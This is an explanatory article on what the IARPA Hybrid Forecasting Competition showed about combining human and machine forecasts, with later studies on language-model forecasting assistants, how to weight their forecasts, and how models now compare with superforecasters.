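# Lessons of the IARPA Hybrid Forecasting Competition for AI forecasting

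## What did the Hybrid Forecasting Competition test, and where did its gain come from?

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2017 and 2020 it tested whether people and statistical models together forecast world events better than people alone. The questions covered topics such as elections, armed conflict, disease outbreaks and market prices. Forecasters answered with probabilities, which the organisers scored once they knew the outcome.

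Language models now answer the kind of questions used in HFC, which remains one of the larger controlled experiments on what machine forecasts add to human ones. Its data are public, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses part of them alongside newer forecasts by language models. HFC's own models were much simpler. Most were time-series models, which project a quantity such as an exchange rate from its past values. Any lesson for current AI is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on what the experiment compared.

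### From ACE to HFC

IARPA had already run a large tournament for human forecasters, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE). It began in 2011 and collected probabilities from crowds to find the best ways to combine them. In *HFC Proposers' Day*, HFC's programme manager, Seth Goldstein (2016), told prospective bidders that one ACE team had beaten the benchmark methods by more than 50%. That team was Good Judgment, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania.

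Other government projects had meanwhile built automated forecasting systems. One Defense Department system made monthly forecasts of insurgency and political instability by country, and an IARPA system made daily forecasts of civil unrest by city from more than 30,000 data feeds. Goldstein complained that hardly anyone had studied how people and such systems should work together. Existing methods generally used one or the other, and most research on combining them either looked at past events or did not involve forecasting.

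Scale was another motive. IARPA planned to ask roughly 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to use human attention sparingly and leave some of the work to machines. It excluded fully automatic entries because it expected that intelligence analysts would always have a part in the process. It also excluded ACE-style methods that combined human forecasts without any machine data, because it did not count them as hybrid even when a computer did the combining.

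IARPA (2017) announced the programme on 18 August 2017, and three teams entered. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a reprint of the agency's announcement, lists the contract winners: HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors; Raytheon BBN Technologies; and the University of Southern California. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017) confirms HRL's award, and Raytheon (2018) valued its own contract at $14.5 million. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the agency's summary of the finished programme, lists only Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California as prime performers and does not explain why HRL is missing. HRL may have left early, but that is a guess.

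The research organisation MITRE tested the teams' systems, with help from Good Judgment, Inc. and the software company Cultivate Labs. The programme ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, about a year earlier than planned.

Most of the published results come from SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), the California team's system. SAGE combined a website where people answered forecasting questions, some of them while seeing a machine forecast, with algorithms that merged the answers into one probability.

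### The Brier score

HFC measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. For each possible answer, subtract 1 from the forecast probability if that answer turned out to be correct, or 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no". If the answer is yes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the answer is no, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 either way. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. Many later studies count only the "yes" term, which turns 0.18 into 0.09 and makes the scale run from 0 to 1, so their scores can't be compared directly with HFC's.

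HFC adjusted the basic scoring formula in two ways. For questions with ordered answers, such as oil price bands, it penalised small misses less than large ones. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes the method, which splits the bands in two at each boundary in turn, scores each split as a two-answer question, and averages the scores. The organisers also scored every forecast on each day that a question stayed open and took the mean, so a correct forecast improved the score more if it came early.

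Goldstein explained that ACE's Brier score of about 0.15 corresponds to assigning a 72% probability to events that happened and 28% to events that did not.

### The two trials

HFC's first trial, in 2018, had serious problems as an experiment. Beger and Ward, who built SAGE's time-series forecasts, recount that volunteers forecast less often than the organisers had expected. Several weeks in, the organisers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to two of the three experimental groups. The third group, which saw charts of past data but no machine forecasts, had only volunteers. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect either what people saw or the mix of volunteers and paid workers, who scored differently. On questions that had a machine forecast, volunteers who saw neither chart nor model averaged 0.28, while paid workers in the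 same position averaged 0.39, the same as the machine. Bugs in the data and the models added to the problems.

The main result comes from the second trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and was cleaner and much larger than the first. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. The trial had 398 questions, open for 87 days on average, each with two to five possible answers. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, quote two earlier questions from the platform. One asked which of three bands Japan's Nikkei share index would close in on a given day. The other asked whether Pakistan would carry out an acknowledged military attack, or suffer one by another country's forces, before a given date.

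This time all the forecasters were Mechanical Turk workers. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of $50 to $200. The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three conditions. MITRE and its partners ran a control group of 538 people, drawn from the same pool, on a different website.

| Group | People | Forecasts | What they saw |
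|---|---|---|---|
| A (control) | 538 | 79,611 | The question, with no charts or machine forecasts |
| B | 190 | 25,163 | Charts of historical data |
| C | 158 | 20,782 | The charts and a forecast from an ARIMA model |
| D | 199 | 27,348 | The charts and several models, with settings they could adjust |

ARIMA is a standard method that predicts a time series from the series' recent values and the method's own recent errors. Only 177 of the 398 questions had a time series, so people in group C had no ARIMA forecast for the other 221. Averaging over all 398 questions therefore dilutes any effect the machine forecasts had on the people who saw them.

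The rules also put the models at a disadvantage. They had to run automatically, and no one could choose data or tune settings for a particular question. New data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before the questions that used them. Under these conditions, the most accurate of the 28 candidate models the team tried was a simple one, an average of ARIMA and one other textbook technique. Benjamin and colleagues caution that the results might not hold for well-developed models built for a particular kind of data.

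SAGE differed from the control website in more than its machine forecasts. Some of its users took a half-hour cartoon course on probability and on how far to trust a model. A recommender ranked questions for each user based on past performance and interests, and hid those that already had plenty of answers. Users who received its recommendations had Brier scores up to 7% lower by the end of the trial than those who saw a standard ordering. Any advantage SAGE had over the control therefore reflects the combined effect of these features and the machine forecasts.

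### How SAGE combined people's forecasts

On any day, SAGE might hold dozens of human forecasts for one question, some of them weeks old and many from people with little skill. The algorithm first kept only the most recent 40% of forecasts and gave less weight to the older ones among them, because older forecasts could not account for later news.

It then gave more weight to people who had better track records, revised their forecasts often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Revision habits and explanations were useful early on, when few questions had closed and nobody had much of a track record.

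The final adjustment was to the forecasts' confidence. Individual forecasters tend to be overconfident, so the algorithm moved their probabilities towards the middle. But averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose ten people each hold a different clue that an event is coming, and each says 70%. The average is 70%, but anyone who held all ten clues would be more confident. The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the average closer to 0 or 100%. SAGE's most accurate version made the average more cautious early in the season, then began to extremize it by a small amount later. It also increased the difference in weight between good and bad forecasters as evidence about them built up.

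Machine forecasts entered at the end, each with the weight of several average human forecasters.

### The gain and its parts

Teams could enter many versions of their method at once. Benjamin and colleagues report that the best official SAGE version scored 0.3065 and the best official control version 0.3398, an improvement of about 10%, which agrees with IARPA's summary. Among the experimental versions, where teams tried riskier ideas, the best SAGE version scored 0.3052 and the best control version 0.3325, an improvement of 8%. Each of these scores is the best of many entries, so it somewhat overstates how well the method performs.

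SAGE's ten per cent improvement over the control was small, at 0.126 standard deviations of the scores (Cohen's *d*). In a translation like Goldstein's, if every question had two answers, the control's score would correspond to giving a probability of about 59% to the outcome that happened, and SAGE's to giving about 61%. The real questions often had more answers, so this is only an illustration, but two percentage points is the right order of magnitude. IARPA had set out to exceed ACE's best methods "substantially". The control used ACE-style methods, but with a crowd of paid online workers and on different questions, so SAGE's lead over it is not evidence that SAGE would have beaten the best ACE forecasters.

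The SAGE team reran the season on stored forecasts, adding the parts of its system one at a time to find out where the improvement came from.

| What the rerun combined | Improvement on the best control score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, by SAGE's human aggregation method | 0.010 | about 31% |
| Control and SAGE groups' forecasts, by the same method | 0.032 | about 97% |
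| Both groups' forecasts plus machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the gain thus came from combining the control's existing forecasts better. The people who made those forecasts had not seen any machine forecasts, and the calculation did not use any, so this part of the gain was not hybrid forecasting by IARPA's own 2016 definition. The team later attributed the advantage mainly to extremizing less, especially at the start of the season. This probably helped because extremizing assumes that a crowd has real information to amplify, and a new crowd of paid workers with no track record may not have had much.

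The largest step, about 66% of the gain, came from adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants, and it is the hardest to interpret. The winning method pooled both groups, which gave it 1,085 people to the control's 538 and nearly twice as many forecasts. Larger crowds usually do better because individual errors cancel out, so some of this step would probably have appeared if the organisers had simply recruited another 547 people to the control website. Pooling was allowed, as Goldstein had told bidders from the start that they would have access to the control group's forecasts, but it means the headline result compares a hybrid system with a human system half its size. A more even test would compare SAGE's 547 people alone with the control's 538, using the same aggregation method for both, but the published breakdown doesn't include this comparison. The average SAGE forecaster was no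 more accurate than the average control forecaster, which also suggests that the gain in this step came from the larger crowd.

However, the 97% is not purely human. Of SAGE's 547 participants, 357 were in groups C and D, where the website displayed machine forecasts whenever it had them. The rerun counts any influence those forecasts had on participants' own probabilities as human. The models may have contributed more this way than directly. In a separate analysis of the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, Benjamin and colleagues found that aggregates of people who could see machine forecasts scored 6% better than aggregates of people who could not, though the difference was not statistically significant.

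Machine forecasts added at the final stage brought the last 3% of SAGE's advantage, or about 0.001 on the Brier scale. This figure looks especially small because they were added last, when the system already held the forecasts of more than a thousand people. On the questions that the strongest model covered, adding machine forecasts at this stage improved accuracy by 2 to 3%, which was also not statistically significant, and it helped more when the team simulated a smaller crowd. Taking both routes together, machine forecasts could account for as little as a thirtieth of SAGE's advantage or as much as two-thirds of it. The upper figure would require doubling the crowd to have contributed nothing, which is hard to believe.

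## Did people who saw a machine forecast use it well?

Most forecasters who saw a machine forecast stayed close to their own opinions, which limited how much it could help them. The SAGE team had designed the website so that the machine forecasts would influence people. Benjamin and colleagues describe the forecasts as a way to anchor people on an objective benchmark and so reduce noise and wild guesses. Psychologists usually treat anchoring as a bias, because people tend to stay too close to a number they have seen even when they know it is arbitrary, but the team hoped a statistical model would give people a number worth staying close to.

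### Estimating the weight people gave the machine

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, measured how far people moved. They treated each final forecast as a weighted average:

final forecast = α × prior + (1 − α) × machine forecast

The prior is the forecast a person would have made without the machine, and α is the weight they gave it, from 0 (copying the machine) to 1 (ignoring it). The average α was 0.86. With that average weight, someone with a prior of 40% who saw a machine forecast of 70% would end up at 0.86 × 40% + 0.14 × 70% = 44.2%, which is 14% of the way to the machine's forecast.

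SAGE did not ask people for a forecast before showing them the machine's, so it had no record of their priors. Abeliuk and colleagues used a control group instead. In the 2018 trial, the team had randomly assigned unpaid volunteers to see either a chart of past values or the same chart with an ARIMA forecast drawn on it. The chart-only group's forecasts showed roughly what the others would have predicted without the machine. For example, if the chart-only group averages 40%, the exposed group averages 44.2% and the machine forecast is 70%, α is 0.86. The researchers estimated α this way for each question in successive time windows, using the spread of the forecasts as well as their average.

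The spread matters because people who all move towards the same number end up closer together. The formula implies that their variance shrinks by a factor of α². It fell from 0.073 without machine forecasts to 0.052 with them, which corresponds to an α of about 0.84. (The paper's text attaches the larger figure to the exposed group, but the labels appear to be swapped, since it describes the change as a decrease caused by exposure.)

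People may have changed their forecasts so little because they were confident in them or because they distrusted the machine. Either would produce a high α, as Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that both play a part. In that experiment, people used AI recommendations to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each additional 10 points of confidence in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about 3 percentage points less weight on the AI, and each additional 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy with about 3 points more.

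The estimate also describes groups, not individuals. The average forecast would shift by the same amount whether everyone moved a seventh of the way to the machine's forecast or one person in seven copied it and the rest ignored it. People in the chart-only group could already see most of the data that ARIMA used, so some of those who seemed to ignore the machine's forecast may have learned the same thing from the chart.

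### Who listened to the machine, and when

Abeliuk and colleagues split forecasters into a more skilled and a less skilled half, based on their accuracy on 126 other questions without machine forecasts. The baseline α was 0.85 for the more skilled half and 0.93 for the less skilled half. In the example above, a more skilled forecaster would move from 40% to 44.5%, and a less skilled one to 42.1%.

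People showed confirmation bias, giving the machine more weight when it agreed with them. The researchers counted a machine forecast as confirming if it gave the group's favoured answer a higher probability than the group did. For a group at 60% "yes", a machine forecast of 80% would be confirming and one of 40% would not. Confirmation lowered α by 0.08 among less skilled forecasters and by 0.04 among skilled ones, though the latter estimate was only marginally significant.

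Skilled forecasters were also better at sensing when the machine would help. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of the chart-only group that the machine had beaten, which nobody could have known when forecasting. When this share was one standard deviation higher, α was 0.046 lower among skilled forecasters and 0.015 lower among the less skilled, though the second change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

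The evidence on anchoring is weaker. The estimates suggest that people leaned more on the machine when the group was more uncertain, the opposite of what Abeliuk and colleagues expected, but the effects were small and at best marginally significant. The regressions also explain only 17 to 18% of the variation in α, so they leave most of what made people follow or ignore a machine forecast unexplained.

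People did rely too much on the machine forecast on some questions. One was about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018. The two groups gave similar forecasts at first, but later the chart-only group moved towards the correct answer while people who could see the machine forecast stayed closer to that forecast. The paper presents this question as an illustration and does not report how common the pattern was, but it can't have been typical, given the average α of 0.86.

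### Was ignoring the machine a mistake?

Whether people used the machine forecast well depends on how good it was. If a person and a machine are equally accurate over many questions but make somewhat different errors, the best combination is a plain average. Someone who puts weight α on their own view gets a fraction 4α(1 − α) of the improvement that the average would bring. The typical forecaster, with α = 0.86, would get 48% of it.

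In the 2018 trial, however, the machine was clearly less accurate than the volunteers, so the best weight on it was below half and may have been close to zero. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that a high α is sensible unless people have strong reason to expect the machine to be more accurate. When they simulated greater trust in machines with good track records, losses from bad models offset the gains from good ones.

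They also simulated different amounts of confirmation bias, which had little effect on accuracy. When a good model's forecast matches someone's view, the view is usually right anyway, so the bias does harm mostly when the model is bad. Accuracy did improve when the simulated forecasters were better at judging when the machine would help. The researchers therefore suggested showing people how well a model is likely to do on each question.

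People in HFC neglected the machine forecast far more often than they over-relied on it, but this probably hurt their accuracy less than an α of 0.86 suggests. It would hurt more if the machine's forecasts were better.

### Skill, adjustable models and training in the 2019 trial

The 2019 trial had better machine forecasts, which beat the average human forecast. Benjamin and colleagues report that access to these forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They standardised scores within each question, with 0 as the average and lower scores being better. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the ARIMA forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for those in the control group.

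The 2019 results are weaker evidence about skill than the 2018 analysis, which measured skill on separate questions. In 2019, "skilled" appears to mean the 25th percentile of scores within each group. Across all 398 questions, the scores of people who saw ARIMA forecasts were more spread out than the control group's, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.96. A more spread-out group has a better top quarter even if its average is no better, and the ARIMA group's average was slightly worse. The machine forecasts may have helped people who knew how to use them and misled others, but the figures don't establish that.

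One group could also choose between models and adjust their settings. Earlier research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can modify it. The SAGE team wanted to see whether this worked for forecasting, but the group very rarely used the controls and did not do well on the questions with charts.

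Training worked better. People randomly assigned to take SAGE's cartoon course were later more accurate than people who had read popular articles about forecasting (*d* = 0.56, a moderate effect), although the two groups had been about equally accurate beforehand. An animated version worked better than a static one. The course taught both probability and how to use the models, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to better use of machine forecasts.

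### Language models as assistants

SAGE showed its machine forecasts as lines on a chart, without reasons. A language model can explain a forecast and answer questions about it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early preregistered test of whether this helps, run in November 2023 with 991 people and six questions. Two groups could chat with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available. One group's version was instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

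Both GPT-4 assistants reduced people's errors, the good one by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. Yet the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the good one's. When researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe that December, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

The overconfident assistant did better largely because of one question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many participants seem to have confused with its price. The table shows errors with and without that question, in units of the control group's standard deviation.

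| Error (lower is better) | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant cut the average person's error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a question with a model that gives numbers may help people think, even when the numbers are poor. A simpler possibility is that many people had little idea of the right order of magnitude, and even a biased number helped them avoid their worst guesses. They had to estimate quantities such as the number of flights in operation worldwide, with no limits on what they could enter.

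Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant still helped the average individual but nearly doubled the error of the group's median (last row of the table). It probably pushed people in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. The good assistant did not have this effect. This result is exploratory and comes from only five questions. The study found no difference between more and less skilled forecasters in how much the assistants helped, although its test of skill was short. It also can't show that having an assistant is better than having none, because every participant had a chatbot.

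Later experiments suggest that people give AI advice more weight than SAGE's volunteers gave ARIMA. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants make forecasts for an imaginary city, see advice and then revise. Recording the first forecast let them measure α directly. When all the forecasts were pooled, α was 0.35 for advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system and 0.45 for advice from a personal AI assistant. When α was calculated for each person and then averaged, it was about 0.6 for both. The pooled figures are lower because they give more weight to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. Participants treated advice from a human expert much the same way. These were exercises for a university course with prewritten advice, so the difference from SAGE's 0.86 may reflect the setting as much as any change in attitudes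 to AI.

People used the advice much less when it took effort to get. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the personal assistant's forecast, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes this fell to 25%, partly because some people ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any round that required a code. The same reluctance to make an extra effort may be one reason people rarely used SAGE's model controls.

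How people use an assistant may matter more than how much weight they give it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 78 people in 26 teams forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Fourteen teams had a language model, and Ming sorted their members afterwards by how they had worked with it. The scores below are Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by 100.

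| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 |

People who used the model to back up an existing guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than the 25 points they would have scored by always answering 50%. This resembles the confirmation bias in HFC, but it hurt accuracy much more. However, two of the groups had only nine people each, teammates had discussed the questions together, and nobody was randomly assigned to a way of working. People who reasoned well with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have differed from the start. Ming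 writes that this group matched or beat the market, but its average of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

### Does it help if the machine can argue its case?

Arguments could help people recognise a good forecast, or make a bad one more convincing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how AI arguments affected people's judgments of scientific and technological claims. In one version, people could question a single AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, which could be true or false. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51% before, 49% after). In another version, two AIs argued for opposing answers, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

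These were factual claims, and the single AI had to defend its assigned answer, right or wrong, unlike an assistant trying to give its best forecast. Still, the result suggests that an explanation alone may not help people tell good advice from bad, and that they do better when they also hear the other side. None of the experiments described here tested this directly for forecasting by showing one group a machine's probability and another group the same probability with reasons, then measuring both α and accuracy.

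### When models see human forecasts

Researchers have also reversed the experiment and shown human forecasts to language models. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts on 31 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told each model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median.

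But averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better, with scores of 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, even though the models had both forecasts and could combine them however they chose. The differences were small but statistically significant. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones might do better.

Other tests also give little reason to show a model the human forecast by default. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether models could tell which way a forecast should move after a piece of news, and found that also seeing the current human forecast did not measurably help. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that accuracy improved when three different models reviewed each other's forecasts, but not when the three were copies of the same model. Seeing another forecast seems to help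 most when it comes from a source with different information or different habits. Showing it too early can reduce that difference. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) measured how much an existing forecast improved when combined with a model's forecast, and found that the improvement roughly halved if the model had seen the existing forecast first.

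## How should human and machine forecasts be combined now that language models forecast well?

SAGE's most accurate method counted a machine forecast as if it came from several people. On questions with a time series, the machine forecast had the weight of eight forecasters of average skill. On other questions, where SAGE relied on cruder models, it had the weight of four. If a question has n current human forecasts with equal weights, the machine's share of the combined forecast is 8/(8 + n) with a time series and 4/(4 + n) without one.

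| Human forecasts | Machine's share, time-series questions | Machine's share, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 8 | 50% | 33% |
| 30 | 21% | 12% |
| 100 | 7% | 4% |

In practice SAGE weighted people unequally, so the machine's share of the weight also rose when the human forecasts were old or came from people with poor records. The team had first tried giving the machine a set fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. Counting it as a number of people worked better because the machine had most of the influence on new and unpopular questions, where there were few human forecasts, and less as more people made forecasts.

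Adding machine forecasts to those of the full crowd improved accuracy by only 2 to 3%. Benjamin and colleagues then deleted random sets of users to imitate a crowd spread over more questions. Human-only forecasts got worse as the crowd shrank, but including machine forecasts protected the combined forecast from this decline. The researchers concluded that the main benefit of a hybrid system was being able to answer more questions with the same number of people.

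Improving on a fixed weight was hard because the team could rarely tell in advance when the machine would fail. Its models did slightly worse than the best aggregate of people who had seen no model, partly because of a few very bad forecasts, some of them caused by faulty data. Late in the season the team trained a classifier to spot machine forecasts that would do worse than assigning equal probabilities to every answer. It scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier for spotting when the machine would beat the crowd scored 0.60.

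### When a less accurate forecast helps

Across questions, the correlation between the scores of SAGE's best model and those of the human aggregate was only 0.3, so the two often did badly on different questions. A forecast like this can have complementary value: it can improve a combination even if it is less accurate alone. Tiwari and colleagues express the combination as

h = g + λ(f − g)

Here g is the existing forecast, f is the new one, and λ is the weight on the new one. If a market gives 70%, a language model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 70% + 0.2 × (55% − 70%) = 67%. When f comes from a machine and g from a person, λ equals 1 − α in the earlier experiments.

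Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the best weight is

λ = E[(f − g)(y − g)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The top line is positive when the new forecast tends to differ from the existing one in the direction of the outcome. The size of the disagreement is not enough, since a model that disagrees wildly and at random gets a weight of about zero.

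The same algebra shows that adding a model can improve the existing forecast even if the model's average squared error is 25% higher, as long as the correlation between their errors is below about 0.89. At a correlation of 0.8, the best combination would cut the existing forecast's average squared error by about 2%, and at 0.5 by about 17%.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar case. They took 4,974 yes/no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market (where the price of a bet serves as a probability), a crowd or a set of statistical models. Four language models then forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecasts. The researchers corrected the existing forecasts for past over- or underconfidence. The best model's loss was 25% higher than that of the corrected forecasts, but combining them cut the loss by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9%). The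 researchers set the weights separately for each source of existing forecasts, using only questions that had already closed.

On 520 of these questions, the existing forecast was an average of simple time-series methods, including ARIMA. The language models added something closer to judgment, which reverses the arrangement in HFC. Adding the models cut the loss by 2.7%, even though they had no data series or search tools.

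The models helped least where many people had already forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. SAGE's rule for time-series questions would give a machine a weight of 0.20 alongside about 32 people and 0.03 alongside about 270. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information a model could add, but the study did not vary participation experimentally, so it can't show that higher participation caused the lower weights.

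Showing the models the existing forecast made their own forecasts more accurate but roughly halved what they added when combined with it. The correlation between the two sets of forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A developer who chose the setup with the best standalone score would therefore have chosen the one that added less. It is safer to collect the forecasts separately and combine them afterwards.

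These results come from small or mid-sized open models without search. The models made their forecasts after the events had happened, but the questions postdated their training data. On a later held-out set of 1,173 questions, the estimated gain was similar, but the confidence interval included zero. The gain could be quite different for current leading systems, because stronger models make smaller errors but may also draw on the same news and market prices as everyone else.

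### A second person as tiebreaker

Organisations often need a yes or no rather than a probability. Julian Berger and colleagues proposed a rule for such decisions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The rule gives the right answer in three situations:

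- The first person and the machine are both right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56).
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098).
- The first person is wrong, but the machine and the second person are right (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168).

These add up to 82.6%, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people and 80% for the machine alone. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule reaches only 86.8%, which is worse than the machine alone, because two mistaken people can overrule it.

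Berger and colleagues tested the rule on 52 yes/no questions from HFC, using 111 people who had not seen any machine forecasts. They counted forecasts above 50% as "yes" and those below as "no". The rule was more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% fewer human decisions, even though the vote called on a third person only when the first two disagreed. However, the machine alone did better than the rule, as it did in all five of their other datasets, which included medical diagnosis and a set of forecasts by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

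The rule saves effort and ensures that a person approves every answer, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the machine. The rule also discards information because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on only 52 HFC questions.

People in the HFC sample agreed with one another far more than with the machine, even after allowing for agreement by chance. SAGE's rule, however, in effect treats people's errors as independent. Suppose that, if they were independent, the machine should count as much as eight people, which would give it a 7% share alongside 100 people. If the errors of any two people instead had a correlation of 0.1, and the machine's errors were unrelated to theirs, its best share would be 47%. That calculation is idealised, and the low weights Tiwari and colleagues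 found on busy questions suggest a smaller share, so estimating the weight from past questions is safer than using either formula.

### How close are language models to the best human forecasters?

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported a system whose results on the benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

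The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system in the report, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final answer. A test found no statistically significant difference between this system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this does not show that they are equally good.

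Good Judgment, the company that helped test the HFC systems, disputed the comparison. It sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, but its objections are specific. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers.

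The newest models and the original superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute compares them by adjusting for question difficulty. The lack of shared questions is an even bigger problem for combining forecasts than for ranking them, because nobody can average their forecasts or measure how far their errors overlap. In July the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

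Good Judgment also objected that models may be copying market prices or crowd forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast for these. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters had seen prices too and that some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the objection applies to both groups.

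Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. This was a demanding standard because entrants saw a price that was ten days older. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have scored at least as well by copying that older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each did beat it when tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because others had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

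A forecaster can score well on these questions mostly by starting from the market price. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. For anyone who already has a market price, the useful figure is how much a forecaster improves on that price.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, provides a more recent comparison with humans. Each season, a team of professional forecasters competes with bots, which are language models that submit forecasts automatically, usually using search tools. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows how the team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

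| Season | Bot team's score per question | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", but these newer results no longer support that claim. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring, so a modest lead for either side was possible then.

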